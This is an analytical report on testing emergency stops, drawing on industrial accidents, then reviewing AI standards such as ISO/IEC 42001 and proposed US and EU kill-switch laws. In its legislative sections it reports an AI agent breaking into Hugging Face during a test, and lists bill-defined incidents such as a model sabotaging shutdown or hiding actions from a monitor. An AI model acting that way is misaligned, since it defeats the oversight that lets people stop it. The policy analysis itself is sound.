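Cameron, the deadman's manufacturer, had a better test, which it used at the factory to make each of the four computers run the sequence alone. The tester cut the power and communications, checked for 30 seconds that nothing happened, then removed the hydraulic pressure and checked that the sequence started within 15 seconds. The tester then repeated the steps in the opposite order. According to CSB, neither pod could have passed with its wiring faults. The 15-second limit applies only to starting the sequence, so the test does not show how long the ram would take to seal a flowing well.

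After the accident, a new industry standard called for testing the deadman as a whole. CSB objected that the system would pass even if only one of the four computers worked. An AI developer with a backup way to halt its model has the same problem. It should test each method with the other disabled, since otherwise a broken method may go unnoticed when the other one halts the model.

Process evidence could have helped here too. Testing a rebuilt valve with both coils powered would have revealed the wiring error. Both Cameron and the rig's owner, Transocean, had written instructions for this test, but CSB found no record that anyone had done it on these valves. An auditor who asked for the record would have had good reason to doubt that the ram would work.

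An industry guideline suggests that the preventer might be reliable enough to reach safety integrity level 2 for cutting pipe and sealing the well, but this estimate covers only what happens after the operator pushes the button. CSB says that even level 1 or 2 is hard to reach once the human response is included.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS, a system on the 737 MAX, if it went wrong. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

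Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it would act again after five seconds if the sensor still gave a high reading. To keep it from acting again, they had to move two cutout switches and adjust the tail by hand.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how Boeing justified relying on the pilots by assuming that they would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told manufacturers to assume that "the pilot will take immediate action". The quoted passage does not define "immediate" in seconds. Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the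 system's safety requirements would be.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in the air also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore covered whether pilots could recognise a runaway tail, but not whether they could do so amid several other alarms.

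Three crews faced this combination in actual flight. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft, the captain used the cutout switches after several activations. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched the system off again, and the crew landed safely. The crew on the next flight, which crashed, countered more than 20 activations over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few.

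The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutout switches too. This stopped MCAS from making things worse but did not return the aircraft to a safe state. It was already so far out of balance that the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered electric tail adjustments, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

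The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts on pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had judged the existing methods of assessing human error not "very satisfactory". The recommendations were based on preliminary findings, and the NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they did not analyse the pilots' actions.

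An AI developer's drills could easily have the same weakness. A drill that stages one clear alert shows only that staff can respond to one clear alert. A real fault might also cause failed requests, customer complaints and alarms from other monitors, some pointing to the wrong cause. A more realistic drill would start with the underlying fault, on a copy of the service if necessary, and let the alarms follow.

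### Browns Ferry

A record of successful stops can also be misleading. Early on 28 June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama scrammed the Unit 3 reactor as part of a routine shutdown for repairs. It had 185 control rods. According to NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of them failed to go in fully, all on the east side of the core. The operators reset the system and tried again, and it took four scrams to insert every rod. NRC (1980) published the log:

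| Scram | Time | Drained beforehand for | Rods still not fully in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1:31:16 am | – | 76 |
| Second | 1:37:20 am | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third | 1:39:12 am | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth | 1:45:17 am | 160 seconds | 0 |

The whole process took 14 minutes. A control rod is normally 90% inserted within three seconds. The delay did no damage, because the first scram appears to have been enough to stop the chain reaction, and the reactor was at only about a third of full power when the process began.

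Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the failure to water in large pipes that should have been empty. As water pressure drives each rod in, the water on the other side of the rod's piston flows into these pipes. The pipes on the east side, which served about half the rods, could hold roughly 300 gallons, but Lanik estimated that only about 40 gallons of that space was free. Once the pipes filled, the pressure on the two sides of each piston evened out and the rods stopped.

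The later scrams fit this explanation. The east pipes normally drained at 11.6 gallons a minute, so the pause before the second scram would have freed about 18 gallons of space. The rods moved about as far as that space would allow.

The rods worked, but they all depended on the same pipes being empty. Testing one rod at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, because a single rod pushes out about three-quarters of a gallon, plus some leakage, and even the nearly full pipes had room for that. After the accident, the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, timed five east-side rods that had failed to go in fully and five that had gone in, and found no difference. It also reported to the NRC that, in two later full scrams, the slowest rods it timed were fully in within 4 and 3.3 seconds, against a limit of seven seconds for 90% insertion.

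An AI developer could make this mistake by testing the stop on one job at a time. Even 299 successes would be little evidence that a central service or network can halt every job at once.

Unit 3's earlier scrams did not guarantee that the next one would work either. Inspectors reviewed 12 of them and found that water had reached the instrument tank at the normal rate. Nobody established where the water came from on 28 June, but one theory is that it had failed to drain after the previous scram, three weeks earlier. If so, a successful stop left the system unable to perform the next one. Running two halts in succession would help an AI developer check for a similar problem, such as a stop gate that doesn't reset properly.

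Level switches were supposed to detect water before it could block a scram. They were in a separate tank on the west side, which was connected to the east-side pipes by about 150 feet of pipe and could drain faster than it filled. Lanik found that the switches could not reliably protect the east side even if every pipe was clear. The operators also tried to drive the stuck rods in individually, but another safety system enforced the order in which rods could move and prevented this.

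NRC inspectors spent about 300 hours on the inspection and found no violations at the plant. However, the NRC already had concerns about this part of the system. NRC's *Issue 41 BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* lists a bulletin on degraded discharge pipes and tanks dated 12 June 1980, 16 days before the accident.

After the failure, the NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to check for water within three days and to carry out two full scrams within 20 days, one manual and one automatic, with more than half the rods withdrawn at the start. Tests at other reactors then showed the importance of venting the pipes properly, and the NRC required a permanently open vent.

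NRC staff found another danger by analysis. If the air pressure that held certain valves shut fell partway, water could leak into the pipes without moving the rods. Lanik put the possible leak at up to 370 gallons a minute, although smaller leaks were more likely. At the maximum rate, the roughly 600 gallons of space on both sides would fill in under two minutes, and a scram might then be impossible. The NRC required reactors to scram automatically when the air pressure dropped. Ordinary scram tests could have continued for years without revealing the danger, because the air pressure would have been normal each time.

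### How the tests differed from the emergencies

In each case, people had tested the stop, or assumed that it would work, under easier conditions than the emergency. At Browns Ferry, tests of single rods put too little load on the shared pipes. The weekly tests on Deepwater Horizon used a different valve from the emergency system, and nobody tested the ram on buckled pipe. Boeing's simulator let pilots concentrate on one problem. Load, equipment condition and people's attention are therefore worth comparing when judging whether a test resembles a real emergency.

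The CSB found a similar flaw after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Workers had overfilled part of the plant, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. That method missed a defect in the float that they could have found by raising the liquid level, as the manufacturer recommended. Similarly, if an AI developer tests its stop function by typing an alert into the paging system, the test can pass even when the monitor that should trigger the pager is broken.

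Some differences between tests and emergencies are unavoidable. For example, cutting pipe every week could wear out the blades. For each difference, a developer should either explain in its safety case why it does not matter or check it another way, such as by analysis or a test on a replica.

### What accidents can't tell us about certification

These accidents show that a stop can fail despite compliance. They don't show how often this happens, because most of the stops that worked have no comparable investigation report.

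Suppose 1,100 plants each needed their emergency stop once, it failed at 100 of them, and investigators find that 90 of those 100 had passed their last audit. Whether this is evidence against audits depends on how many of the other 1,000 plants had also passed, which the accident reports would not show. If 900 had passed, the stop failed at about 9% of plants whether or not they had passed, so the audit was useless as a predictor. If 990 had passed, the stop failed at about 8% of the plants that passed and 50% of those that did not, so the audit was a very good predictor.

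A better way to answer the question is to compare certified and uncertified organisations, for example by comparing injury rates at companies with and without ISO 9001 or ISO 45001, the standard for managing health and safety at work. A lower rate among certified companies would not by itself show that certification made them safer, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it. Researchers would need to follow similar companies before and after certification.

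Injury rates are also only indirect evidence of whether emergency stops work. Most workplace injuries have nothing to do with an emergency stop, so a company could greatly reduce its falls and cuts without testing the valve that closes its blind shear ram. For AI developers, it would be more useful to compare how certified and uncertified companies perform in unannounced shutdown drills with the same time limit.

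## What ISO/IEC 42001 and related AI standards require

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company that develops, sells or uses AI can have its management of AI certified against it. The standard applies to organisations of any size and type, so the same text covers a frontier model developer and an estate agent that uses a chatbot. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) is an identical Indian edition. The standard gives an auditor grounds to ask for a shutdown test, although it doesn't require one or limit how long a shutdown may take.

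### How the standard works

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's other management standards.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4 Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers |
| 5 Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6 Planning | Assess risks, choose how to treat them and set objectives |
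| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled records |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans and check that they work |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

Clause 4 affects how much a customer can rely on a certificate, because it lets a developer certify only part of its organisation. The certificate could cover the developer's chatbot but not the API through which a bank uses the same model.

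Clause 6 covers the decisions about stopping. The developer first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society. For each risk that needs treatment, the developer chooses measures, called *controls* in the standard. It compares its choices with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It may leave out any of the 38 and add controls of its own.

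The result is a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and gives the developer's reasons for including or excluding each one. The developer can exclude a control because its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The developer therefore decides whether the system needs a stop function and how fast that function must be.

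Nine of the 38 controls cover the life cycle of an AI system, from requirements to event logs. The others cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, data, information for outsiders, use of AI, and suppliers and customers. Twenty-five of the 38 require the organisation to document something. Only one uses the word "capabilities", and it concerns a way for outsiders to report harm.

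### The controls that bear on stopping

Several controls could apply to a shutdown or rollback, although none mentions either.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define and document how it will check the system, and the criteria for using those checks | A plan for tests of its own choosing |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Document a deployment plan and ensure that the system meets the appropriate requirements first | A plan, and a check against its own requirements |
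| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define and document what continued operation needs, including monitoring, repairs and updates | A plan |
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Decide what documentation users, partners and authorities need, and provide it | A record |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | A record |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Document a plan for telling users about incidents | A plan |
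| A.9.2 Responsible use | Define and document processes for using AI responsibly | A plan |

The verification and validation control comes closest to requiring a shutdown test. But the developer chooses what to test, so testing accuracy and bias without testing shutdown could still satisfy it.

The guidance for the deployment control recommends release criteria, such as required tests and approvals. A developer that made a timed halt one of those criteria would have to ensure that the system passed it before each deployment.

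The guidance on operation and monitoring recommends that performance assessments resemble real operation as closely as possible, and mentions deliberately introducing faulty data or processes to see what happens. This is good advice for anyone designing a drill, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS fell short on this point. But the guidance applies it to how well the AI system performs, such as its error rates and processing times, so developers have to work out for themselves how it applies to a stop function.

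Customers cannot switch to a fallback if nobody tells them that the model has stopped, so incident communication matters. Any timeline in the guidance on this control is for notifying people, not for ending the incident.

For responsible use, the guidance suggests having human reviewers with the authority to override the system's decisions. This helps when an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application. It provides much less assurance about a fault that affects every application at once, because overriding one decision leaves the system running.

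### Where rollback appears

The standard mentions a rollback plan and turning off features once, in the guidance on technical documentation in Annex B. Both are examples, and they are several steps away from a requirement:

1. The control in Annex A requires the organisation to decide what technical documentation each group needs and to provide it.
2. The guidance in Annex B recommends documenting how to operate the system responsibly.
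3. This documentation "can include" a plan for managing failures.
4. The failure plan can include, "for example", a description of a rollback plan or of turning off features.

ISO uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. By the last step, the rollback plan is only a possibility.

The opening paragraph of Annex B describes its contents as a starting point, and as guidance that will not always be suitable or sufficient. Clause 6 requires the organisation only to *consider* this guidance. This is confusing because the annex's heading labels it "normative", which in a standard normally means that the organisation has to comply with it. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*, present the annex as recommendations to follow where possible.

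A developer has to give a reason in its Statement of Applicability for excluding the whole control on technical documentation. If it includes the control but has no rollback plan, it does not have to explain why, because Annex B exempts its own guidance from that rule. An outsider therefore may not be able to tell from the statement whether the developer has a rollback plan.

The exception is when a developer has identified a faulty update as a risk and chosen rollback to treat it, which makes rollback one of its controls. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the Statement of Applicability has to reflect all identified risks and the controls for them. A customer who wants to know whether a developer can roll back an update should therefore ask for this statement as well as the certificate. The developer may refuse, because it has to make its necessary controls available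 to interested parties only "as appropriate".

### Certified without ever timing a shutdown

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for its customers. The company's risk assessment finds that the agent might pay fraudulent ones. The company adds a spending limit, a human check on payments above $10,000, and a written procedure for disabling the agent. It includes all 38 reference controls in its Statement of Applicability. Its release criteria cover how accurately the agent reads invoices. An internal auditor confirms that the shutdown procedure exists and that the people named in it have had training.

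The company has assessed its risks, chosen controls, documented them and audited itself. An external auditor could find all of this in order and recommend certification, even though nobody has ever disabled the agent. No clause specifically requires the company to measure how long a shutdown takes.

A determined auditor could still ask for a demonstration of the shutdown procedure. The best basis is clause 8.3, which requires the company to carry out its risk treatment plan and "verify its effectiveness". The shutdown procedure is part of that plan, so the auditor can ask how the company knows the procedure works. Clause 8.1 also requires the company to monitor whether its controls are effective. Clause 9.1 requires it to choose measurement methods that give valid results and to keep the results as evidence.

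The company might reply that two managers reviewed the procedure and found it adequate. Whether this is enough depends on what the company planned, because the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A review can confirm that the company maintains a shutdown procedure, if that was the planned result, but only a timed test or a real incident can confirm that it can disable the agent within ten minutes, before the next batch of payments leaves.

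Companies have a reason to be vague about how quickly they can stop an AI system. A company that commits to ten minutes has to prove it at every audit, while a competitor that promises only a procedure can show the auditor a document. The auditor can partly correct for this by questioning the risk assessment. If an agent sends a batch of payments every 15 minutes and the assessment doesn't mention how quickly somebody has to stop it, the company may not have understood the risk. But that is a matter of judgement, and another auditor might accept the same assessment.

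A developer that wants its certificate to mean more can write the stop time into its own management system. It could add a control such as "halt every hosted copy within 15 minutes" and let the clauses do the rest:

- Under clause 6.2, it makes the 15 minutes an objective, names the person responsible and decides how to evaluate the results.
- Under clause 8.1, it sets criteria for the halt and makes sure that services from outside suppliers, such as cloud hosts, are under control too.
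- Under clause 8.2, it reassesses the risks when it proposes a significant change, such as a much more capable model.
- Under clause 9, it decides when to time the halt, keeps the results and puts them before senior management.
- Under clause 10, it finds the cause of any failed drill, looks for the same fault elsewhere and checks whether the correction worked.

Clause 10 would have been useful after OpenAI's slow shutdown of a research run in September 2026, when an expected automatic pause did not happen. A certified developer with a 30-minute limit in its management system would have to establish why the pause failed, check whether other runs had the same fault, and keep a record for the auditor's next visit. A management system can thus help get a stop repaired after a proof test reveals that it is broken.

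The developer would still choose its own limit. Fifteen minutes would satisfy the standard, as would two minutes or two hours, if the developer could justify the figure in its risk assessment.

### What certifiers have to do

ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. These additions cover the technical knowledge that audit teams need, how long an audit should take, remote audits, and how to sample organisations with several sites. An auditor who follows ISO/IEC 42006 may be better at noticing an untested shutdown procedure, but the standard adds no stop requirement for developers, who still have to meet only ISO/IEC 42001 and their own documented commitments.

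Independence rules limit what an auditor can do about such a gap. A certifier may point out opportunities for improvement, but it may not recommend specific solutions, carry out its certification clients' internal audits under any name, or advise those clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. In the invoice example, the auditor could tell the company that nobody has tested its shutdown procedure, but could not design the drill. The restriction is sensible because an auditor who designed the drill would later have to judge it.

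ISO also requires certifiers to carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note, this covers damage that results from a breach of the organisational duties in ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. The certifier's insurance is therefore not a guarantee of the agent for customers who lose money because the agent did not stop.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can include certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and use that certificate to avoid duplicate testing. This would save work on matters the management system audit had examined, such as whether the developer controls its records. The certificate should not replace a timed halt of the AI system unless someone already timed one for the management system, because otherwise there is no earlier test to duplicate.

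### Standards that deal with stopping more directly

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses stopping a system more directly. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for people to have clear responsibility for doing so. A developer that followed it would need working mechanisms as well as documents, but the item sets no time limit.

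Under another item, MEASURE 2.6, developers should evaluate the system regularly for safety risks and demonstrate that it can "fail safely". Their safety metrics should reflect, among other things, response times when the system fails. The item doesn't specify a response time, but a developer that never measured one would have trouble claiming to follow the item.

NIST has also published a table that matches its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For MEASURE 2.6, the table lists the guidance on event logs, monitoring and verification, along with the clause on repeating risk assessments. None of these requires a measured response time or a demonstration that the system fails safely. For the item on decommissioning AI systems safely, the table lists the guidance on operation and monitoring, which does not mention decommissioning in the published standard. A company that used the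 table to claim that its ISO certificate covered NIST's framework would therefore overclaim on both items.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers *controllability*, which is whether a person or another outside agent can intervene in a system while it runs. It describes how to observe the system's state, move it to a different state, and verify that these abilities work. It also covers how to transfer control, what resources that takes, and how to verify the transfer. This is closer to a stop function than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because people need to observe a system's state to know when it has reached a safe one. TS 8200 applies to automated AI systems in general, so it does not set one time limit for all of them.

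ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI and functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508. It covers three situations: using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design safety functions. As an ISO technical report, it contains information but no requirements. The TS 22440 series is intended to build on it with requirements, guidance and worked examples.

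A stop gate outside the model is a conventional safety function, so its developer can test it as other industries test theirs, without waiting for new AI standards. A monitor that uses one AI model to detect dangerous behaviour in another is harder to test because the safety function itself contains AI.

The Australian government's technical standard for AI covers rollback in the most detail. *Statement 36* recommends that government agencies have a strategy for introducing new versions and returning to old ones while limiting damage to data. Agencies should split traffic between the old and new versions during an update, and check that a service is stable before sending users to it. If a failure meets predefined criteria, the system should automatically return to the last stable version. For any other failure, people should analyse it and decide what to do.

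Automatic rollback removes the human decision from the stop time, but the rest still depends on settings that the agency chooses. Suppose a health check runs every 30 seconds, three failed checks in a row trigger the rollback, and moving the traffic takes one minute. If the fault appears just after a check, the rollback is complete after:

3 × 30 seconds + 60 seconds = 150 seconds

*Statement 36* sets no time limit, so an agency that ran the check every ten minutes would need 31 minutes and would still have followed the recommendation. The tests it recommends take place before the service receives traffic. They don't include a rehearsal of returning to the old version, so an agency's first attempt to do so could come during an emergency.

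A rollback triggered by a health check can miss harmful output, because the check typically confirms only that a service is running and responding. A model that gives dangerous answers would still pass. Unless the agency has defined harmful output as a critical failure and has a monitor that can detect it, the rollback won't start until a person notices the problem.

| Document | What it offers on stopping or rollback | Time limit | Test |
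|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls that the organisation chooses, with rollback as an example | None | Whatever the organisation needs to verify its own controls |
| NIST's framework | Mechanisms to deactivate a system, and safe failure | None, but metrics should reflect response times | Regular safety evaluation and a demonstration of safe failure |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A framework for intervening and transferring control | No common limit | Approaches to verification and validation |
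| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Methods for combining AI with safety functions | None | None required |
| *Statement 36* | Automatic return to the last stable version | None | Checks on a service before it receives traffic, with no rollback drill |

### Why Europe needs more than ISO/IEC 42001

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing the text. Its wording on rollback is therefore the same in Europe as in India. National standards bodies in CEN's member countries had until September 2026 to adopt the standard.

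Its new status does not make it sufficient for the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard* can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has argued that standards centred on the organisation do not meet the Act's requirements, because the Act regulates high-risk AI systems as products. ISO/IEC 42001 supports this criticism. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be positive or negative, and bases the AI policy partly on how much risk the organisation is willing to take. A company could decide that taking an hour to shut down a system was acceptable given its business objectives, while a product regulator would consider whether the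 delay put people at unacceptable risk of harm.

The criticism can be overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. But the organisation still decides which risks to accept.

European committees have been writing separate standards for the Act. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. Although written for the Act, it would again mainly produce evidence about procedures. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency. It is the natural place for rules on how to test whether a system can be stopped, because Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system.

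### The case for leaving stop times out

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it was never meant to set stop times, and that each organisation should work out its own risks, choose controls to match and check that they work. No single stop time could suit every organisation the standard covers, because the time available differs so much between systems. A detailed list of requirements might also encourage companies to satisfy the list and stop thinking about what could go wrong, as the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case did.

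On this view, stop times belong in product standards. Standards become more prescriptive as their field becomes more specialised, according to the University of Edinburgh slides. In machinery, for example, ISO 9001 sets no stopping distance for a press, and this is not considered a defect because ISO 13855 provides a formula for it. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 recommends a similar division, describing integration with sector-specific standards, such as those for medical devices, as essential. A company that makes an AI-controlled infusion pump can use ISO/IEC 42001 for good management and a medical device standard for specific safety requirements.

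The defence is sound for products that have such a standard, but much weaker for a general-purpose model that a developer hosts for millions of users. None of the documents compared here sets a maximum time for halting the model, a method for measuring that time, or a required number of successful tests. Model developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certification still have no equivalent of the formula that press manufacturers must use to position light curtains, even without ISO 9001 certification.

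A product standard could name a few kinds of harm, set a maximum stop time for each or a method of calculating it, and specify the tests, all without a new management standard. Developers could then include this requirement among the controls in their Statement of Applicability, and an auditor who asked them to verify its effectiveness under clause 8.3 would have a number to check.

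## What laws require of a shutdown capability

Neither the AI standards nor the AI laws and bills discussed here set a time limit for stopping a system, though a legislature could. Some of these laws and bills would require a company to be able to stop its system, and others require a written plan for managing risk. Very few require anyone to test whether the stop works, and the clearest example of such a requirement comes from financial trading.

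| Law or bill | Where it stands | Main demand | Check on whether the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US bill, in committee in late November 2026 | Capability | Only after a company confirms that it has obeyed an emergency order |
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, applies from December 2027 | Capability | Testing before sale, with no set stop time |
| SB 1047 | California bill, vetoed in 2024 | Capability | Yearly audit of compliance |
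| SB 53 | California law | Written plan | None required |
| RAISE Act | New York law, applies from January 2027 | Written plan | None required |
| Right to Compute Act | Montana law | Written plan | None required |
| RTS 6 | EU rules on algorithmic trading | Capability and written plan | Yearly self-assessment and tests |

A government may be able to order a shutdown without any of these. The US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Even if the government clearly had the power to give the order, the company might not be able to carry it out in time.

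### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large cloud provider that sells access to another firm's model could therefore have its own duty to be able to stop it. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a model released in January 2027 until at least January 2028, however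 dangerous it was. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The bill sets no time limit for stopping a system and requires no periodic tests. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, but these would not be due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules. The department might try to write a test into the rules, arguing that a company can't know it has maintained a capability it never tries. A company could reply that Congress required only the capability and didn't ask companies to demonstrate it.

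The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version. These measures resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The department would also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After considering all this, it could decide not to require a rollback capability.

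In an emergency, the bill lets the Secretary order any of the required actions, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The Secretary could therefore issue an order before anyone was hurt. Unexpected capability alone would not count, although the developer could still stop the model voluntarily.

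The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding, which would lengthen the time needed to stop a system. A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and activity records, notify users, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". An appeal would not suspend the order. After the company confirmed compliance, the department would verify it through an audit, the system's own data or an inspection.

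This verification could produce better evidence than any document, since inspectors would be examining a real halt, but it would come too late to help in that emergency. The faults in the control pods of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer were also discovered because the crew needed it in a real emergency.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of finding it. A broken stop gate could well qualify, so a developer that found one in a drill could keep the model running for a month while repairing it. By comparison, the NRC gives reactor operators 12 hours to shut down when too many control rods are slow.

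Some leniency makes sense because a company that expects a fine for every fault it finds will look for fewer faults. But the 30-day grace period starts when the company discovers a fault, so it never starts for a company that never tests. Requiring periodic tests would fix that. Congress could also limit the grace period to faults that the company found and reported itself, and require the company to restrict the model during that period.

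The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it, because its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, a CyberScoop opinion article against the bill, makes the same complaint. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays inside its sandbox, since developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but much less sense once the agent has reached another company's computers.

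The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced. Lieu's election as chair of the House Democratic caucus should help, since his party takes control of Congress in January, but President Trump may not sign the bill. He has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several areas of AI policy but considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

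Another bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the company in charge of it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill in September, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

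Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new federal department that could order a dangerous system disconnected or made inoperative. Companies would also need the department's approval before releasing their most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The approval process would be a good time to ask for a timed halt, because a regulator that can withhold permission is in a much stronger position to demand proof than one that has to wait for an incident.

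### The European Union's stop button and power of recall

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, and the system must then halt "in a safe state". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure.

This is close to how safety engineers think, because it specifies the condition the system has to reach as well as the button. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can build the measure in or tell the organisation using the system what to do. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much is enough.

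Article 9 of the Act strengthens the duty by requiring providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, and a provider that never tried the stop button would have trouble showing that its system does. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and neither article sets a maximum stop time or an interval for repeating the test.

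Article 14 also applies to a particular system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system built on a general-purpose model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The hospital's stop button has to halt that system safely, presumably by handing the queue to a nurse, but it doesn't have to stop the underlying model for anyone else.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

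Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power from 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), which also reports that outsiders don't know whether it has done so, because the AI Office, which supervises these models, publishes nothing about it.

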